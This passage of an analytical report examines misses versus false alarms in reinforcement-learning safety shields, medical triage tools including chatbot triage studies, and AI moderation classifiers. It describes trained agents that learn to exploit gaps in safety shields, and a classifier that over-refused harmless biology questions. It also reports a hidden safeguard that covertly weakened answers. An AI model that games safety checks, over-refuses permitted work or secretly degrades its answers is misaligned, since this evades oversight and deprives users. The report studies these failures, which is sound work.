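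Even a simple cap can help a great deal. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a grid with slippery tiles next to lava, using caps of 1% and 0.1%. Agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Agents with no shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

### Why test accuracy misleads

A hypothetical environment has 100 states, each with nine safe actions and one unsafe shortcut that brings a high reward. Two shields make different errors on these 1,000 actions.

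| | Shield A | Shield B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcuts allowed, out of 100 | 5 | 10 |
| Safe actions allowed, out of 900 | 600 | 880 |
| Accuracy | 69.5% | 97.0% |
| Share of states with harm, agent choosing at random | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Share of states with harm, agent always taking an open shortcut | 5% | 10% |

Under Shield A, the agent has about six safe actions in each state. If it chooses at random, it takes the shortcut about one time in seven in each of the five states where one is open. It therefore does harm in 5% × 1/7, or 0.7%, of states. The same calculation for Shield B gives 10% × 1/9.8, or 1.0%.

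Shield B scores much better on test accuracy, blocking only 20 safe actions while Shield A blocks 300. In a trial with a randomly acting agent, harm would be just 0.3 percentage points higher under Shield B, which many designers would accept for so much more freedom. But training teaches the agent to take the shortcuts. Harm then rises sevenfold under Shield A and almost tenfold under Shield B, widening the difference to five percentage points.

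These figures assume that the agent visits every state equally often. If it can return at will to a state with an open shortcut, it could take that shortcut every time, and the rate of harm could approach 100% under either shield. Halving the misses would then do little to reduce harm unless it closed every shortcut the agent can reach.

This selection effect depends on the rewards. If unsafe actions bring no more reward than safe ones, training does not favour them, and testing with a randomly acting agent gives a more accurate estimate of the shield's safety. A penalty for accidents can also remove the incentive, but only if the penalty multiplied by the probability of an accident exceeds the extra reward.

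An experiment by Brorholt and colleagues comes close to testing the effect directly. In an environment called crossroads, the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other gives a higher reward, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state on the way. In a second environment, called gravity, the agent earns rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier.

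The shield allowed actions with an estimated risk of up to 5%, but it calculated that risk over a limited number of future steps. Brorholt and colleagues varied this number and trained agents 100 times at each setting. The table shows the average reward and the share of episodes in which the final policy reached an unsafe state.

| Steps included in the risk | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe |
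|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At 75 steps or fewer, the crossroads shield let the agent onto the risky road. The agent could not leave the road afterwards, so this single wrong decision at the start made the final policy exactly as dangerous as one trained with no shield. A strong penalty for accidents did not keep the unshielded agent off the road, because rewards on the road came more often than accidents.

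In gravity, even the shortest calculation halved the danger, so a shield with gaps can still help. The gap in crossroads arose because the calculation stopped too early. A trained network's mistakes are more scattered, and an agent might find them harder to discover. A more direct test would be to plant known errors in a shield and count how often trained agents used them.

### What too much caution costs

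In the gravity results, extending the calculation from 100 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the reward from 8.27 to 1.24. Much of the lost reward was due to poor probability estimates. When Brorholt and colleagues gave a shield the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, more than twice the reward of the 100-step calculation at roughly the same risk.

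Blocking also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would improve those estimates. If a shield wrongly allows an unsafe action, the agent tries it, and the resulting accidents can correct the estimate. But the agent never tries a safe action that the shield wrongly blocks, so that error can last indefinitely. Brorholt and colleagues found that a pessimistic shield could close off large parts of an environment in this way.

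The remedy was to let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of training steps and choose at random from all actions. Without this, agents in two of the five environments failed to find better routes. Ignoring the shield this often carries little risk in a simulator but would be hard to justify on a real road.

A strict shield can also leave the agent with no permitted action. Jansen and colleagues point out that no policy may satisfy a very tight restriction. The shield then needs a fallback, such as choosing the least risky action, and its protection depends on how well it ranks the actions it would otherwise block. For the first 1,000 episodes in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, the pessimistic shields classified almost every action as too risky and relied mainly on the fallback. Tightening the limit further would have changed little, because the shields had no data for ranking the actions.

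An overly cautious shield can even cause accidents. Ju and colleagues varied how far ahead their critic predicted a robot's falls. Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, gave the best results. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and more likely to raise false alarms under new conditions. The shield intervened more, the robot performed its task worse, and in some tests it fell more often.

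### Shields that relax as they learn

An adaptive shield starts out strict and allows more as data accumulate. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. The shield allows the train to accelerate only if it could still stop in time with the weakest brakes consistent with the data so far.

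A train travelling at speed v with braking rate b needs a distance of v² ÷ 2b to stop. Suppose it travels at 20 metres per second and its braking rate is known only to be at least 0.5 metres per second squared. The shield must then keep 400 metres clear, plus the distance covered before the next check. If later measurements show that the rate is at least 0.8, the shield needs to allow only 250 metres for stopping, and the train can run faster.

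Measurements contain noise, so any such bound could be wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore give the shield a safety budget, the total probability of error it may accept. Each new bound uses part of the budget, and once the budget is gone, the bounds stay as they are. If the designers' model of the environment is correct, the agent stays safe with probability at least one minus the budget.

The agent can learn when to use this budget and which measurements to combine, which creates another opportunity for selection. If it could see the measurements first, it might pick those in which noise had made the brakes look strong, and so get a more permissive shield. Feng and colleagues prevent this by hiding the values until the agent has chosen, and by not letting it reuse a measurement in a later update.

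The experiments compared agents with no shield, an adaptive shield or a fixed shield. The table shows average results for four of the tests.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
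| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash in any of these tests, during training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one. With the fixed shield, the robot never learned to cross the river, because the shield could not use what the robot discovered about the bridge's position. In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield could loosen its restrictions once there was evidence that the other aircraft was also trying to avoid a collision.

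These results depend on experts who can write a correct model and prove statements about it. The method of Brorholt and colleagues requires less expert knowledge, but in one of their environments the agent's pursuit of reward distorted the shield's estimates. The agent flew an aircraft that had to keep its distance from another. It visited high-reward states more often, so the shield had more data on them and a narrower range of possible risks. A pessimistic shield judges each action by the highest risk in its range, so the high-reward states seemed safer than states the agent had rarely visited.

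For example, suppose an agent has flown one route 1,000 times with 80 accidents, and another route 20 times with none. At 95% confidence, a cautious estimate puts the risk at just under 10% for the first route and about 14% for the second. The shield would rate the first route as safer even if the true risk of the second were only 1%. Brorholt and colleagues found that this kind of shield could keep the aircraft on the imperfect route it had found first. The agent earned slightly more, and took slightly more risk, than with a shield that had the true probabilities.

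Updating the shield more often made the final policy less safe in aircraft but safer in gravity. In aircraft, the policy was unsafe in 12.9% of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% when it was updated every 2,000. Frequent updates may have committed the agent to a route before it had explored others. In gravity, 0.0% of episodes were unsafe at the shorter interval and 8.2% at the longer one.

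### Concentrating caution where the critic is uncertain

A critic that overestimates the danger of every action will miss fewer dangerous ones, but it gives the agent less guidance. Many agents learn from the slope of the critic's estimates, which shows how to change an action to make it safer. If training pushes all the estimates up, the slope can shrink or disappear.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) presents the Uncertain Safety Critic, a method that applies most of its caution where the critic's uncertainty is high. It scores uncertainty by how much a small change to a training example would alter the critic. The weight given to caution is log(1 + uncertainty), and it doubles if the predicted cost is above average. The method also retrains the critic on the examples with the highest uncertainty, using estimates from similar examples with lower uncertainty.

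The paper reports about 40% fewer safety violations, but the comparison is with an agent that had no safety critic. The table gives the average reward and cost (a measure of safety violations) per episode on two of the six tasks. In CarButton1 and CarButton2, a simulated car presses buttons while avoiding hazards, and CarButton2 has more hazards.

| Method | CarButton1, reward | CarButton1, cost | CarButton2, reward | CarButton2, cost |
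|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

On CarButton1, the new critic reduced cost by 37%. The ordinary and conservative critics reduced it slightly more, but with the new critic the agent lost no reward. On CarButton2, an operator who cared mostly about violations would choose the ordinary critic, despite its very low reward. The new critic had the lowest cost on three of the other four tasks, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation in the results.

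Ju and colleagues train five critics and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. Their shield relies on the more pessimistic predictions. They compare it with SafeFall, an existing method for predicting falls, by training both on flat ground and then pushing the simulated robot on flat and uneven ground.

| | SafeFall, flat | New critic, flat | SafeFall, uneven | New critic, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
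| Accuracy | 62.0% | 61.6% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| Miss rate | 16.8% | 8.0% | 24.8% | 17.6% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Average warning before a fall, in steps | 12 | 30 | 17 | 25 |

In the paper, "positive" means safe, so a missed danger is a "false positive". On flat ground, the two methods have almost the same accuracy, but the new critic misses half as many dangers. It also gives 0.6 seconds of warning instead of 0.24, which leaves the shield more time to correct the robot's movements.

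The accuracy figures do not fit the error rates. Miss and false-alarm rates this low would normally mean an accuracy of at least 74% in every column, so the published accuracy may measure something different. The tests of each predictor as a shield are more useful evidence. Both predictors worked about equally well when Ju and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions, but the new critic kept the robot upright more often when they pushed it.

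The shield is generally pessimistic, but it makes smaller corrections when the five critics disagree, to avoid forcing large changes based on doubtful predictions. Disagreement therefore makes an alarm more likely but weakens the response to it. With the paper's settings, the weakening is probably slight in most situations.

Uncertainty matters most when an agent moves from a simulator to a real machine. Engineers often prepare for this with domain randomisation, training the agent in many versions of the simulator with different friction, weights and so on. But a policy can be safe on average across 100 versions and still fail in the one that most resembles the real robot. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) makes the training pessimistic by building uncertainty about the gap between simulator and reality into the safety limit. The paper proves a safety guarantee for the method and reports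 that it kept two kinds of real robot safe with little loss of performance.

The shield can also adjust its caution after the move. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, propose one that estimates hidden properties, such as friction, from the agent's latest movements. When the agent is close to a hazard, the shield works as follows:

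1. Sample several actions from the agent's policy.
2. Predict the state that would follow each action.
3. Work out how far that state would be from danger, and subtract a margin based on recent prediction errors.
4. Choose at random among the actions with the best positive scores. If no score is positive, take the action with the highest.

The margin is meant to cover the prediction error 98% of the time. If the shield always found a safe action, the long-run violation rate would be at most 2%. If it failed to find one at 3% of steps, the limit would rise to 2% + 3% × 98%, or about 4.9%.

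Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with values for gravity, friction and three other properties between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested the robots with values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5, and with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages risky actions, consistently balanced reward and safety well, while several other methods became erratic.

The model that predicts the next state learned from 1,000 episodes recorded with an already trained agent. Such an agent probably spends little time in the most dangerous states, so the predictions may be least accurate where the shield is most important. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the recorded data cover extreme conditions poorly. They recommend using the shield as one of several safeguards and testing it on rare events and deliberately hostile settings.

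## Medical triage

The designer of a shield usually decides how much risk it may allow. In trauma care, professional bodies publish numerical limits on hospitals' misses and false alarms, and they allow far fewer misses.

Triage also usually has more than two outcomes. A typical scale for people seeking advice has four levels: care at home, an appointment within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department now. The only possible error is under-triage (too low a level) for an emergency and over-triage (too high a level) for a case that needs no doctor. A tool that always picked a middle level would therefore get both kinds of case wrong.

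### Limits on under-triage in trauma care

The American College of Surgeons limits under-triage to 5%, but the Dutch Health Care Institute allows up to 10%, according to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*. The limits on over-triage are looser. The American guidance accepted rates of 25% to 50% in 2006 and narrowed this to 25% to 35% in 2014. The Taipei study reports that no inclusive trauma system (one in which all of a region's hospitals take part) currently meets the under-triage limits with an acceptable rate of over-triage.

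Injuries are hard to judge at the roadside. The American Association for the Surgery of Trauma explains that no manageable list of criteria could identify every patient who needs a full trauma team without including others. The American College of Surgeons' criteria therefore deliberately include patients who turn out not to need one. Studies link under-triage, the failure to identify patients who do need a full team, to higher mortality.

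*‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a review of the trauma triage tools used by ambulance crews in Britain and abroad, found that none had a stated target for balancing sensitivity against false alarms. Older tools favoured sensitivity, and newer ones seem to favour fewer false alarms. One possible reason is that economic studies have found highly sensitive triage poor value for money. Several British ambulance services also introduced revised tools during the COVID-19 epidemic to keep major trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and kept using them afterwards. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* identified four tools as the best for England, and concluded that the choice between them depends on how common major trauma is and how much each kind of error matters.

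How a hospital counts can affect whether it meets its limit. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden* compared the country's former and new rules for calling a full trauma team. The false-alarm rates and accuracies in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| | Former criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Severely injured patients who did not trigger a full team | 50 of 93 | 39 of 79 |
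| Miss rate | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| Under-triage by the "matrix" method | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Over-triage (share of full-team calls) | 71.3% | 72.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Accuracy | 86.8% | 79.4% |

The matrix method divides the number of severely injured patients missed by the number of all patients who did not trigger a full team, most of whom had minor injuries. By this measure, the former criteria met the 5% limit, although they missed more than half of the severely injured patients. The new criteria look worse on the matrix method and on accuracy but slightly better on the miss rate. The changes in both measures of under-triage could be due to chance, and severe injuries were more common under the new criteria (11.4% of patients, compared with 7.8%), which affects accuracy and the matrix figure. Still, a hospital that judged the update by accuracy could reject it for the wrong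 reason.

The benefit of an update can also fade. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covers 281,268 injured patients in a large regional trauma system. When the system introduced updated criteria, under-triage immediately fell by 15.2%. It then rose by 2.4% a year for five years, undoing most of the initial gain. An operator who checked the miss rate only at launch would not have seen the later rise.

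An average miss rate can also hide a group of patients for whom the criteria work badly. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* reports that 254 of 1,060 severely injured patients, or 24%, did not get a trauma team on arrival in 2023. Thirty-eight of them died, of whom 37 had suffered a low-energy fall and 36 were over 64. The figures suggest that criteria for Norwegian hospitals should be designed with particular attention to older people who fall, though they do not show that a trauma team would have saved the patients who died.

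### The ChatGPT Health study

Chatbots now give triage advice to patients without a crew or nurse to check it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service within its chatbot, on January 7, 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports tests of the service that began two days later.

The study used 30 clinical scenarios, each written in two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added objective data such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each of these 60 vignettes was presented under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. This produced 960 responses. The prompt asked for an explanation, a confidence score and one letter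 from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. The table shows the results for these.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
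| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did best on the middle levels. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its accuracy across the table, which covers half of the vignettes, was 66.2%. In the other half, two neighbouring levels counted as correct, and about 96% of responses fell within the accepted range. Accuracy across all 960 responses was therefore about 81%, but this overall figure doesn't show how often the model missed emergencies.

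In everyday use, emergencies would probably be much rarer than in the test, so accuracy would be an even weaker measure of how well the tool handles them. The table applies the study's results to an invented mix of users: 30% need only care at home, 50% need a doctor within weeks, 19% need a doctor within 48 hours and 1% need the emergency department. It also compares these results with those of three hypothetical versions of the tool.

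| Version | Emergencies missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 51.6% | 72.2% |
| Catches every emergency | 0% | 72.7% |
| Misses every emergency | 100% | 71.7% |
| Misses every emergency, but halves over-triage of home-care cases | 100% | 81.4% |

Catching every emergency instead of none raises accuracy by only one percentage point, while sending fewer people with minor complaints to the doctor raises it by almost ten. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy would therefore pick the one that sends fewer people with minor complaints to the doctor.

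A comparison within the study shows a weaker form of this pattern. Triage was 77.9% accurate for vignettes with objective data and 54.6% accurate for those without, mainly because the data prevented over-triage of mild cases. But 56.2% of emergencies were missed with the data and 46.9% without. The difference is only three responses, so it may be due to chance.

The extra misses all came from one scenario, a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. ChatGPT Health missed this emergency in none of 16 responses without test results and in 5 of 16 with them. In its explanations, it named the condition but cited stable vital signs and the patient's ability to sip fluids as reassuring. In the other scenario, a worsening asthma attack, it missed the emergency in 28 of 32 responses. Its explanations there often mentioned that the patient could still speak in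 full sentences.

The conditions had little effect on the vignettes with one correct answer. Where two levels were acceptable, reassurance from friends or family made recommendations change more often (13.3% of responses instead of 3.3%). Race and gender had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule out a meaningful difference by race.

The researchers also tested a separate alarm, a banner that directs users to a suicide helpline, on 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It appeared for only four. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt included no laboratory results, but in none of the 16 when the prompt included normal results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

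In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", which is a stronger claim than the counts support. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had thought of a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient had not. It was badly unreliable, but these rates are too similar to show that it favoured lower-risk patients.

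### Objections to the study

In the published peer-review file, one reviewer pointed out that the emergencies with a single correct answer covered only two conditions, and that asthma accounted for most of the misses. The reviewer also argued that 16 near-identical versions of a vignette are not 16 independent tests. The 51.6% figure therefore comes from two scenarios and is weak evidence of how often the tool would miss emergencies in general.

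The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health directed the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Adding these responses to those for the original emergencies would lower the under-triage rate to 17% (33 of 192). The researchers conclude that the tool recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is progressing. The results fit that conclusion, but the two original emergency scenarios are not enough to establish it.

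The reviewers also asked how the researchers had assigned the levels of urgency. Three physicians judged each vignette separately using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Mount Sinai calls them independent, but the peer-review file shows that all three co-wrote the study. Other doctors might still choose different levels.

Another objection was that real users write differently and can choose their own form of answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their clear, complete vignettes probably made the task easier, so performance with real users was unlikely to be better. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a randomised study of 1,298 British adults that gives this some support. Given full written scenarios, chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended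 appropriate care 56% of the time. These figures fell to 34% and 44% when participants described the scenarios in their own words, partly because they left out important details.

OpenAI argues that unrealistic test conditions made the tool look worse. A company spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations where patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still available to a limited number of users. Another told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. Follow-up questions might well bring out the missing details, but the company's replies include no measurement of how many emergencies the tool catches when it can ask them.

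### Replications and later models

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 original vignettes to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They left out the variations in race, reassurance and other factors, but changed the wording of the case and the answer format. Two language models converted free-text answers into letters.

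| Wording and answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Accuracy varied by less than six percentage points, but the rate of under-triage tripled. The most accurate format missed 10 of 48 emergencies, compared with 8 for the original format.

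In free text, the models often advised patients to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a symptom or test result got worse. The scoring models counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours", and therefore as under-triage. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department. The results do not show how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring, but they do show that one format is not enough to measure a miss rate. On the unvaried vignettes, ChatGPT Health itself had under-triaged only one of four emergencies.

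In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran all 960 prompts through OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that bases its answers on retrieved medical literature. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies and over-triaged 68.0% of home-care cases. When it gave a triage level, it was right 71.3% of the time.

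That accuracy excludes 31 responses to clear cases in which OpenEvidence declined to choose a level. If these are counted as wrong, OpenEvidence gave about 320 correct responses out of 480, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 318. But OpenEvidence missed 8 emergencies, compared with 33 for ChatGPT Health. All the refusals were in low-urgency cases without objective data, where declining to answer is relatively harmless.

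*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 invented psychiatric cases, spread equally over four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 763 of their 786 errors were over-triage. The under-triage rate can't be compared with ChatGPT Health's because the cases were too different. But the test included older and newer versions of four models, so it shows how accuracy and sensitivity changed between releases.

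| Older and newer version | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Change in emergency sensitivity, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| Grok-3, Grok-4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |

Gemini became much more accurate and slightly less sensitive, and Claude Sonnet did the reverse. But each model was tested on only 28 emergencies, so Gemini missed just one more than before and Claude two fewer. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the changes in sensitivity as small and inconsistent. The newer Gemini also made about 29 fewer errors of other kinds, so even if the difference in sensitivity is real, whether the newer version is safer depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than those other errors.

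The 15 chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in similar ways, and much of the variation between them came from where they set the thresholds between urgency levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more.

Some of that over-triage was avoidable. Adjusting each chatbot's labels while keeping its ranking of cases raised accuracy without lowering emergency sensitivity. A four-level scale has three thresholds, and only the highest one decides whether an emergency gets immediate care. An operator can therefore raise the lowest threshold to send fewer mild cases to a doctor without missing more emergencies. The adjustment was tested on reworded descriptions of the same cases, so it may work less well on new ones.

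The chatbots' own confidence would not have helped to find the misses. They reported high confidence in all 23 of the under-triaged emergencies.

OpenAI has since updated its models, and *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Physicians also found fewer missed warning signs in its answers than in those of older models. But the announcement gives no under-triage rate, and its headline scores combine urgency with qualities such as clear communication. OpenAI later made the health service widely available (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

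### The Swedish mammography trial

In breast screening, AI has reduced misses without adding false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

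The trial compared complete screening systems at the operating points they used. A lower threshold for recalling women would have raised both sensitivity and false alarms. Because only sensitivity rose, the AI group did better on missed cancers and false alarms taken together, however the two are weighted.

The software's mistakes were also easier to catch than those of a chatbot advising a patient at home. A low score meant that one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, and that radiologist could still notice a cancer the software had rated as unlikely. When ChatGPT Health tells someone with a dangerous asthma attack to wait, only the patient can correct the mistake.

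The trial also followed the women after screening, whereas the chatbot studies and the chest X-ray training experiments compared outputs with labels. Follow-up finds interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these are cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed. Without follow-up, those misses would have counted as correct "safe" decisions.

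Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensitivity in screening is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening finds, so it rises even if the additional cancers are slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient. A clear fall in interval cancers, especially advanced ones, would be stronger evidence that the higher sensitivity protects women.

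## Moderation of language models and the pressure to cut false alarms

The operator of a chatbot filter rarely learns which dangerous requests it missed, because users who got what they wanted have no reason to report it. Any harm may come months later, with nothing to connect it to the conversation. Breast-screening programmes, by contrast, find out about many of their misses, because an overlooked cancer eventually causes symptoms and a doctor records it. The filter's false alarms are easier to detect, since a user whose harmless question is blocked notices at once and can complain or switch to another service.

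Suppose a filter checks 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. It misses 10% of the dangerous requests and flags 0.1% of the safe ones, so each day it produces 10 misses and about 10,000 false alarms. If one in 100 false alarms leads to a complaint, the operator receives 100 complaints a day and probably hears about none of the misses. The operator then raises the threshold, which halves the false alarms and doubles the misses. Complaints fall to 50 a day and accuracy rises, but none of the figures the operator routinely collects include the 10 extra misses a day.

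An operator who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it, without deciding that misses matter less. TWGuard's developers, for example, preferred the adapted version with the fewest false alarms, although it also had the most misses. A widely reported disaster would push operators to lower the threshold. They can also look for misses by testing a filter on known dangerous requests, but that takes deliberate effort, whereas complaints reach them without any.

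### Claude Fable 5 from June to September 2026

Anthropic was cautious at first with Fable 5, which launched on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

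Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

In early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback in any subject. Biologists encountered the filter far more often than most users, so this average is a poor guide to their experience. The AI newsletter *The Batch* reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that one outside evaluator, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

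Complaints began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that they centred on a different safeguard, which, without telling users, weakened the model's answers about building advanced AI systems. Anthropic apologised and made this safeguard visible. Users cannot complain about false alarms they cannot see, so a hidden safeguard attracts fewer complaints, but the operator also loses an easy way to find those false alarms.

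The visible safeguards drew criticism too. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that blocked harmless biology questions became a running joke, and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. The founder of a company that routes requests to AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

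An informal test from the launch period, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests that the classifier was inaccurate as well as cautious. The test used 120 harmless multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 on virology. It blocked 9 on college chemistry, 8 on college medicine and none in the other four subjects. With so few questions, the gap between biology and virology could be due to chance, but a classifier that recognised hazardous biology well should have blocked virology more often than school biology.

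In August, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It first rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, to describe harmless uses in more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%.

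Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, which could mean 99% of the time or 90%. The announcement gives no miss rate for either version.

The 85% drop could therefore come from a better classifier, a smaller safety margin or both. Anthropic attributes it to a better classifier, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving into a band of very likely harmless requests that the launch version blocked as a precaution.

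Three miss rates, measured on the same dangerous requests, would separate the two explanations. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Version | False-alarm rate on biology requests | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier at launch | 40% | 1% |
| Old classifier with a higher threshold | 6% | 8% |
| New classifier, if only its quality improved | 6% | 1% |
| New classifier, if its quality improved and the margin shrank | 6% | 4% |
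| New classifier, if only the margin shrank | 6% | 8% |

Comparing the new classifier with the old one at launch shows whether the system now misses more harmful content. Comparing it with the old classifier at a higher threshold shows whether retraining achieved anything that raising the threshold could not.

The choice of test requests also matters. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Such requests are probably common among the borderline cases that the safety margin used to cover. A test with only blatant requests could therefore show no change in the miss rate even if the classifier missed more of the disguised ones.

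Comparing the two versions also requires using the same definition of danger for both. The August update changed the rules as well as the classifier, and some requests that the classifier was supposed to block under the old rules may now be allowed. If Anthropic labelled the test requests by the new rules, letting these through would not count as a miss.

Even if only the margin shrank, the update could still be justified. In the invented figures, it would stop flagging 34 of every 100 harmless requests and miss 7 more of every 100 dangerous ones. If 1 in 100,000 biology requests were dangerous, this would avoid about 486,000 false alarms for each extra miss, though each false alarm only sends the user to a weaker model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a missed request could lead to, and Anthropic describes the possible harm from misuse in biology as catastrophic.

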